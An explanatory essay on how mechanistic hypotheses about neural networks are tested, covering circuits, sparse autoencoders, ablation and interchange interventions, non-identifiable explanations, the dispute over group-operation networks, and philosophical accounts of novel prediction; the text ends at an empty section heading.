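# Novel prediction as evidence for mechanistic hypotheses about neural networks

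## What is a mechanistic hypothesis about a neural network, and how is it usually tested?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers set by an automatic training process. Engineers can read all of these numbers and still not know how the network gets from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers pick a behaviour of a trained network and propose which internal parts carry which information and how those parts combine to produce the behaviour. Such a proposal is called a mechanistic hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that understanding a network's mechanism should let people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. This is a much higher standard than most tests in the field use.

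### The parts of a small transformer

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a network small enough to examine piece by piece. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their connection weights to be zero. One task for these models is closing strings, which are pieces of quoted text. A programmer can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark has to match, so after `print("hello` the model should predict a double quote.

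The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks of characters (here an opening bracket and its quotation mark make one token), and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, and the model uses the list at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. A neuron is a unit that produces a single activation at each position.

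MLP layers, which work on each position separately, alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions using several *attention heads*. At position i, a head computes a query, q_i, and at each position j ≤ i it computes a key, k_j, and a value, v_j. It converts the products of the query with the keys into positive weights a_ij that sum to one, then writes the weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j at position i. Roughly, the queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies.

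Gao and colleagues traced string-closing to two steps. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron, which they call the quote detector, has a positive activation on both kinds of opening quote. A neighbouring neuron, the quote type classifier, is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. In a much later layer, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote, where the detector is active, and carries the classifier's sign to the last token. A positive sign favours a double closing quote, and a negative sign favours a single one. The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

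A set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour, like this one, is called a *circuit*. The properties that the two neurons track are called *features*. Neurons in ordinary networks seldom track just one feature; most respond to several unrelated ones. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

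To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a version that takes a list of activations x and computes a longer list h = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then uses h to compute an approximation of x, x̂ = Dh + c. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate approximations, and the second penalises using many entries of h at once. Researchers treat each entry of h as a candidate feature.

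The features an autoencoder finds are only candidates for the features the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million entries, the model's performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of its training compute. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder, so the researcher's choice of data shapes a hypothesis before anyone tests it. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

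### What the hypothesis predicts

The string-closing hypothesis makes three kinds of prediction. For *outputs*, it predicts that the model will favour a double closing quote after a double opening quote. For *internal activations*, it predicts that the classifier neuron will be positive at one kind of opening token and negative at the other. For *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to the activations, it predicts that flipping only the classifier's sign at the opening quote will make the model close the string with the wrong mark.

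These predictions differ a lot in how much they bear on the mechanism. Anyone who knows Python would predict the matching quote without looking inside the network, so on ordinary code the output prediction hardly tests the hypothesis. The intervention prediction is much more specific to the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues ran a version of this intervention on an ordinary dense model, which they had connected to a sparse model through trained translation layers. They fed in a double-quoted string and pushed the quote-type signal towards its single-quote value, and the probability that the dense model gave to a single quote rose steeply.

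Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers often evaluate an interpretation by predicting what an intervention will do, but rarely by predicting outputs on unseen inputs. This is understandable, because output predictions are uninformative on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs they can be very informative, because the mechanism and the obvious rule may give different outputs.

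### The usual tests

*Probing* is the test that takes the least work. A researcher records activations at one place in the network on many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, and trains a simple classifier (the probe) to recover the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that place. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this doesn't show the network uses the information there, and cites language models that encode grammatical properties their training task doesn't require. In the string-closing model, a probe for quote type would very likely succeed at places that play no part in closing the string, because the two opening tokens already differ at the input.

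*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a component for some behaviour by removing the component's contribution and observing how the behaviour changes. The crude method sets the component's activation to zero, but the component may never take that value in normal operation. Many researchers therefore prefer mean ablation, which fixes the activation at its average over a set of reference inputs. Gao and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their circuits and found that the models still did the tasks. When they ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed. Each small circuit was therefore close to sufficient for its task, and also necessary.

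The choice of inputs to average over matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, an early and much-studied circuit analysis, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They took their averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task. When they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over the copying, and such compensation has been a problem for ablation since. An ablation result therefore reflects both the loss of a part and the rest of the network's response to that loss. Even a clean result shows only that a part matters, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from knowing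 what the part does.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it has on a different input. For example, Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound-classification network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one early module with its output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's classification changed. An advantage of patching is that the component really does take the new value on some input. However, patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. If two lines of code differ only in their quotation marks, patching between them shows where information about quote type moves through the model, but not what the model uses to detect that the string is ending.

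The *interchange intervention* adds an explicit algorithm to compare the network against. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which treats a hypothesis as a small causal model whose variables should correspond to parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the operation as running a causal model on a "base" input while fixing some variables at the values they would have on a different "source" input. The researcher does this in both the hypothesized algorithm and the network, then checks whether the outputs agree.

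*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses addition as an example. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, with an internal variable for the carried one. The base input might be 17 + 25, which needs a carry because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and the source input 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the algorithm runs on the base with the carry set to its value from the source, it returns 32. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on the base and overwrite the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 32. This prediction is demanding because 32 is not the correct answer to either sum.

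Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree. For the carry variable, the best match that Mueller and colleagues found anywhere in Llama-3.1 8B scored 66%, and the best in Gemma-2 2B scored 46%, which they judge to be chance level. A variable for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions scored 93% or more in the best layer of each of three models. From the low addition scores alone, we cannot tell whether these models add without carrying the one or whether Mueller and colleagues searched in the wrong place.

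For whole circuits, the usual summary is a *faithfulness score*. Write m for some measure of performance, commonly the gap in logits between the right and the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues define

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the full model favours the right quotation mark by 4 logits, the empty one by 0 and the circuit by 3, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's performance on this measure.

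The score is only a proxy for faithfulness in the ordinary sense, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. A circuit could reproduce the average gap but be wrong on individual inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing every signal outside the circuit changes the conditions in which the remaining parts operate, so a circuit may score highly partly because it suits those altered conditions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits do not fully pass a stricter procedure, causal scrubbing, in which the behavior must survive when the supposedly irrelevant parts are set to any value they take in normal running, not just their average.

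### Which data the tests use

Researchers normally draw the inputs for these tests from the same source that suggested the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target score on their string-closing prompts, and they express confidence in the mechanism for prompts of this kind. Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates. Mueller and colleagues keep separate examples for discovery and testing, as is standard in machine learning, but both sets come from the same tasks. Only the task with the two names has a private test set containing names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

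Testing on held-out examples protects against flukes in the particular sentences a researcher used, but not against peculiarities that all the sentences share. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard workflow returns one circuit per dataset, and reports that circuits from different variants of the same task can score poorly on each other's inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) says that existing discovery methods overfit to the dataset they are given. Rival hypotheses can also pass the same tests on familiar inputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that an explanation validated only on the distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend new kinds of input as a natural stress test.

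An input can be "new", however, relative to the model's training data or to the data the researcher used to build the hypothesis. It is *in-distribution* relative to either dataset when it is of the same kind as the data in that set, and *out-of-distribution* when it differs in kind. An input can therefore be out-of-distribution for the model, for the hypothesis, for both or for neither.

The string-closing model was trained on billions of tokens of Python, and the researchers' prompts for this task represent a tiny fraction of that data. A long docstring with apostrophes in it could be routine for the model and still be unlike anything used to form the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues ran some checks across the whole training distribution. Replacing the head's query with a constant there did less than a fifth as much damage as deleting it, which supports that part of the hypothesis. But only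 some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning outside the task prompts.

A hypothesis can also be tested on text that is common in the model's training data but unlike the data used to form the hypothesis. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) still scores heads on a run of 1,000 common tokens repeated once. Hardly any training text looks like these sequences. Ordinary prose, which the model has processed in bulk, is therefore new data for a hypothesis based on them.

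In some experiments the test inputs are new in both respects. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using only strings that two different rules classify the same way. They examined the models' attention on strings of that kind and used it to predict how each model would classify strings that the two rules classify differently.

The line between familiar and new inputs is not always clear. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training text of a commercial language model, so they may have to guess whether an input is new to it. It is also debatable whether putting fresh names in an old template makes a new kind of input. But some cases are clear. A hypothesis built on one kind of input implies something definite about another kind, and the network then behaves that way. The question is whether such a hypothesis is better supported than one that has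 only fitted familiar data.

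## How can a wrong account fit all the familiar data?

When two properties always occur together in a dataset, no test on that dataset can show which of them a network is tracking. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine translation. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" leaves the doctor's gender open, but Spanish grammar requires one, and a model translates it as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", with the masculine article *el*. Suppose researchers find a neuron whose activation determines whether the model writes *el*, and in all their data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" would fit the neuron equally well, but the neuron would be evidence of bias only if "doctor" were correct, because the model would then be inferring gender from profession.

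The usual tests can't distinguish these labels. A probe for "doctor" and a probe for "male" would be the same probe, because the two properties label the data identically. Ablating the neuron would remove the masculine article under either label. A sentence in which only one of the properties is present would help, such as "The doctor lost her stethoscope". If the neuron tracks doctors, the model should write *el* here, and if it tracks males, it should not. "The nurse lost his stethoscope" reverses the two predictions. The researchers' data contains no such *discriminating inputs*, meaning inputs on which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

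The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a general version of this problem in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the second claim implies that any emerald first examined later will be blue.

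Rivals to a mechanistic hypothesis need not be as contrived as "grue," an artificial property. Recent experiments using the field's standard methods have found large numbers of rivals made from ordinary parts.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have set. To find out whether explanations are usually identifiable, they trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

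Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first listed every possible circuit in it and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. The same neuron can be interpreted as different gates, depending on the threshold above which it counts as "on". For example, a neuron that sums two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so it is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. An interpretation counts only if the gates assigned to all the neurons fit together, but the circuits still had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or some 45,500 in total.

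Researchers can also start from an algorithm and search the network for activations that match its variables. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions, which replace an activation with its value from a second input. They found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

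As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These are all toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

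The researcher chooses which parts to keep and where to divide activations into "on" and "off", and four possible inputs do little to constrain those choices. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a small example that shows why. A network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B, though each leaves out half of what the network does. The two circuits have the same structure, so they are equally simple by any general measure.

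A different kind of test settles this case. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. More generally, if at least one candidate correctly predicts the result of every test on a network, adding a test can shrink the set of candidates that do so but never enlarge it. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for both inputs and interventions that distinguish the candidates.

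The set will not necessarily shrink to one. The interventions to try are obvious in the two-node example but hard to find in a large network. The 159 mappings for XOR had already passed interchange interventions, and because XOR has only four inputs, there were no new inputs to test them on.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

The search method can also hide some of a researcher's freedom to fit the data. To carry out an interchange intervention, a researcher has to know where the network stores the variable, which may be spread over many neurons. Researchers usually pass the activations through an invertible function called an *alignment map*, which is supposed to gather the variable into a few coordinates. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input, then reverse the map and let the network continue. An automatic procedure trains the map until the network's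 outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice do little more than rotate the space of activations, but the theory behind the method permits any invertible function. *Causal Abstraction* presents that theory as a common language for a field that needs to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction on the map, the theory offers no protection against such stories.

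Their theorem concerns any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. It states that some alignment map makes the two match perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell each input from every other.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
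- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. After a swap, the coordinates still determine the algorithm's output, and the reversed map can return activations that make the network produce it. The map then implements the algorithm, so the network doesn't have to contain anything like it.

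A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it by training, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. Their task was completing a sentence that mentions two people, like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Their algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained flexible non-linear maps on language models of several sizes with random weights, which cannot do the task, and the maps reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match at every stage from the start of training.

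Training does not always find a map. In a separate task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small for that algorithm.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of the spurious success. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable but say they cannot formally justify this intuition. A linear map may therefore miss real mechanisms, but researchers who drop the restriction are left with maps that can find mechanisms anywhere.

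Testing on new kinds of input can also expose a spurious map. The flexible maps did well on ordinary held-out sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. A map that had captured how the model handles word order should have worked for any names.

### Explanations of random networks

Models with random weights are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know that training has put no mechanism in them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for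 the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

The AI version uses BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. As with the salmon, running many tests produced false positives, and the standard correction for multiple tests fixes this.

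A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, and probably not by luck. Random layers scramble the information about which words a sentence contains but still preserve it, so a probe can presumably distinguish "wonderful" from "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about either word.

The fault lies in the comparison with random guessing, which credits the network with information that was already in its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and computing

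p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This change of baseline made a large difference in three experiments:

| What the probe predicted | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer did much better | No layer was statistically distinguishable |
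| Parts of speech, from BERT | Probes did well, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did better |
| Locations of named places, from Pythia-160m | Even the input embeddings did much better | The final layers did better |

In the result for places, much of what the probe found was already in the input embeddings, before the network's layers did anything. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, whereas passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. Training the layers did add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. In the sentiment result, BERT may still compute something about sentiment that this probe, on averaged activations from 1,000 sentences, could not detect.

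Beating a random network is easy, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that training made a difference, but not that the researcher has described that difference correctly. The translation neuron would probably pass this test easily whether it was labelled "doctor" or "male".

### The dispute over group operations

Two research teams have reached incompatible conclusions about the same kind of network. The networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another always gives one of the same 120. These permutations and the operation of combining them form the group S₅. Each network receives two permutations, a and b, passes them through a single hidden layer, and scores each of the 120 possible answers. It should give the highest score to the combined permutation, ab.

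Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Their account relies on a *representation*, ρ, which assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network converts a and b into matrices, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c by computing

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)).

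Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c = ab, c⁻¹ undoes ab and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the representation that mattered most in their main network, the trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. The score therefore depends on how many objects c and ab put in the same position.

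They had several kinds of evidence for this. Just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the main representation, the loss, which measures error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing at random. When they replaced neurons with the matrix entries that their account specified, the loss fell by 70%.

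Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the neurons track cosets, such as the set of all permutations that take a particular object to a particular position.

Take a neuron that tracks whether the combined permutation moves object 5 to position 1. The permutation applied first moves object 5 to some position k. The one applied second moves whatever is in some position m to position 1. Object 5 therefore ends up in position 1 exactly when k = m. The neuron adds two numbers, one from each permutation:

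| Position (k or m) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the permutation applied first | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the permutation applied second | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero if and only if k = m. The network replaces negative sums with zero, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. The 25 combinations of object and position are together enough to identify the combined permutation.

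Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. If the two numbers work by cancelling, reversing the signs of both should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should greatly reduce it. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They also replaced the step that discards negative sums with one that makes them positive, and the loss fell. They argue that the matrix multiplication account gives no reason to expect this, but that it makes sense if only whether the sum is zero matters.

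They also had an explanation for the first team's results. A network that counts how many cosets ab and c share produces scores that correlate with the traces. For the cosets in the example, the count is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, which is what the trace measures. The two accounts can therefore agree on the scores of wrong answers as well as on which answer scores highest.

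New inputs could not show which account was right. S₅ has 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations, so a computer can check every possible input in a couple of seconds. The trained networks get essentially all of them right, as both accounts predict. Researchers can hold some pairs back during training to test whether a network has learned the general rule, but either mechanism would produce that rule. Evidence that distinguishes the accounts has to come from the weights, or from interventions that put a network into states that none of the 14,400 pairs produces.

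Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set out to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The success of the original interventions was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed. It supported the coset account only modestly, though failure could have counted heavily against it.

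Both teams were right about the individual neurons. Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's weights draw on a single representation, and Stander and colleagues observed that the weights are roughly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's embedding with both properties must have a more specific structure, based on what they call a *ρ-set*. This is a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, much as suitable rotations and reflections rearrange the corners of a tetrahedron. For the main representation of S₅, the smallest such set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair.

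The earlier accounts did not fully explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. The coset account constrained the weights so loosely that many networks could fit its description and still give wrong answers. The new account also explained why networks learn the main representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest ρ-set for that other representation has ten vectors, so a complete circuit would need 100 neurons instead of 25.

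To evaluate the accounts without new inputs, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, which rest on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input. Their program uses the proposed explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It calculates how far the right answer's score is above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer in the idealised network, then how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. The share of input pairs for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

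Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed 100% accuracy. The check based on the ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs. The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

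The coset explanation guaranteed 0% throughout, but this doesn't refute it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues accept that theirs may have been too pessimistic about the details that the coset account leaves open. A low guarantee may reflect a poor proof, although a high one is strong evidence for an explanation. The dispute has so far ended with the two accounts partly combined. The neurons have the properties that both teams reported, but neither team had the full mechanism, and about half the networks still lack a satisfactory explanation.

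Jaburi later returned to the dispute with Ayonrinde. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), they use it to argue that the field needs general criteria for choosing between explanations, and they draw a list from the philosophy of science. When deciding between rivals, they give most weight to simplicity, being hard to vary and fruitfulness. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to absorb contrary data. They define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation gives to data unavailable when someone proposed it. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of their criteria.

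*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such criteria as a legitimate way to narrow down the candidates, but points out that they may still leave several, as simplicity does in the example with two nodes. Fruitfulness is also hard to apply to S₅, where researchers already have every input. An explanation of these networks could still make predictions about interventions nobody has tried or networks nobody has trained.

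## What makes a prediction new?

In the simplest sense, a prediction is new if nobody knew the result when someone proposed the hypothesis. Philosophers call this *temporal novelty*. Karl Popper gave the best-known example in *Science* (1957), a lecture on how to tell science from pseudoscience. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the Sun in the sky should look slightly displaced. Astronomers could photograph such stars only during an eclipse. When Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919, the photographs showed the displacement. Popper was impressed that everyone before Einstein would have expected a different result, so the observation could have refuted the theory.

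Popper called such predictions risky and held that confirmations should count only if they come from risky predictions. A theory that can explain any outcome makes no risky predictions. Popper once described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would now presumably count this case as part of that experience too.

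A prediction can come before the observation and still carry no risk, like the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's approach, originally wanted theories to predict facts that were "hitherto unexpected", which Carrier explains in *On Novel Facts* (1988) as both unknown and improbable in the light of accepted knowledge.

The objection to temporal novelty is that it makes the value of evidence depend on when the evidence was discovered. Newton would get no credit for deriving Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because astronomers already knew them. Lakatos therefore also counted old facts as novel if a theory explains them in a new way. But the philosopher Elie Zahar pointed out that a new theory gives a new explanation of nearly everything it covers, so almost any fact would then qualify.

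### Mercury's orbit

In 1973, Zahar proposed a different definition, under which a fact is new for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem situation that governed the hypothesis's construction. Zahar's example was the movement of Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, which shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift, but in 1895 Simon Newcomb reported an excess of about 41 arcseconds per century, just over a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915, Einstein calculated from general relativity that the excess should be 43 arcseconds. The prediction was not temporally novel, since astronomers had known about the excess for at least twenty years.

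According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that Zahar had conflated two kinds of novelty. A fact has *problem-novelty* if explaining it was not among the problems the theory was meant to solve. It has *use-novelty* if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the theorist hoped all along to explain it.

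Mercury's orbit has use-novelty but not problem-novelty. Explaining it was part of the problem Einstein was working on, although Zahar believed otherwise. Vincenzo Fano describes the history in a chapter of *Artificial Minds, Realism and Evidence in Science*, edited by Ternullo and Antonelli (2025). Einstein mentioned the problem in a letter in 1907. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the anomaly from an earlier version of general relativity and got the wrong value. Einstein later remembered this as one reason for abandoning that version. But he built the final theory from general principles, such as the local equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and adjusted nothing to get 43 arcseconds per century.

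According to Fano, a fact loses its novelty if a scientist uses it to fine-tune a theory, but not if the scientist uses it only as a test the theory must pass before anyone accepts it. Fano admits one partial exception in Einstein's case, where the anomaly in Mercury's orbit indirectly shaped the theory. Einstein had assumed that space is flat where gravity is weak, and realised while working out the orbit that it need not be.

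### Facts used and facts needed

Under use-novelty, whether a fact supports a theory depends on how the theory's author arrived at it. Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that if two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same fact could support it for one and not the other. Carrier adds that historians often cannot establish the route. They have traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to the gas that escapes when metals are recovered from their ores, to the weight that metals gain on heating, to the disappearance of diamonds at high temperatures, and to the composition of acids. Any of these facts that Lavoisier used to build his theory cannot support it, but the others can.

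Gardner proposed counting a fact as new if the person who built the theory did not know it. Carrier replies that usually only the theorist can say what the theorist knew. Another problem is that the less a scientist knows, the more facts can later count in the theory's favour. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) makes a similar complaint about novelty in general and proposes judging a theory by what it entails.

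John Worrall kept the idea of use-novelty but made it depend on which facts a theorist needed to build the theory, rather than on how the theorist actually arrived at it. Many theories have a core claim and free parameters, which are quantities the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The two-slit pattern is then not a new prediction, because the physicist needed it to fix the wavelength. With the wavelength fixed, the theory also implies a pattern for a single slit. On Worrall's account, this counts as a new prediction even if the physicist has already seen the single-slit pattern many times.

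In another chapter of Ternullo and Antonelli's volume, Vincenzo Crupi turns this idea into three conditions. A fact F strongly supports a theory T if

- there are other observed facts, E, such that T and E together imply F;
- T alone does not imply F; and
- E and F are logically independent.

In the example, E is the pattern from two slits and F is the pattern from one. Crupi compares this to cross-validation in statistics, where a researcher fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. He concedes that an artificial theory could meet the conditions trivially if it consisted of arbitrary claims that lead from E to F.

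When a theory has no clear parameters, it is often hard to tell which results a theorist needed to build it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, think temporal novelty still has a role in such cases. If a result did not exist when the theorist settled on the theory, the theorist cannot have fitted the theory to it, so nobody has to reconstruct how the theory was made.

Eric Barnes defines novelty by how a person came to endorse a theory rather than by how the theory was built. He counts a result as new for someone who publicly endorsed the theory on grounds that did not include observing that result. This avoids the puzzles about how the theory came about, but the same result can still be new for one scientist and old for another.

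### Comparison with rivals

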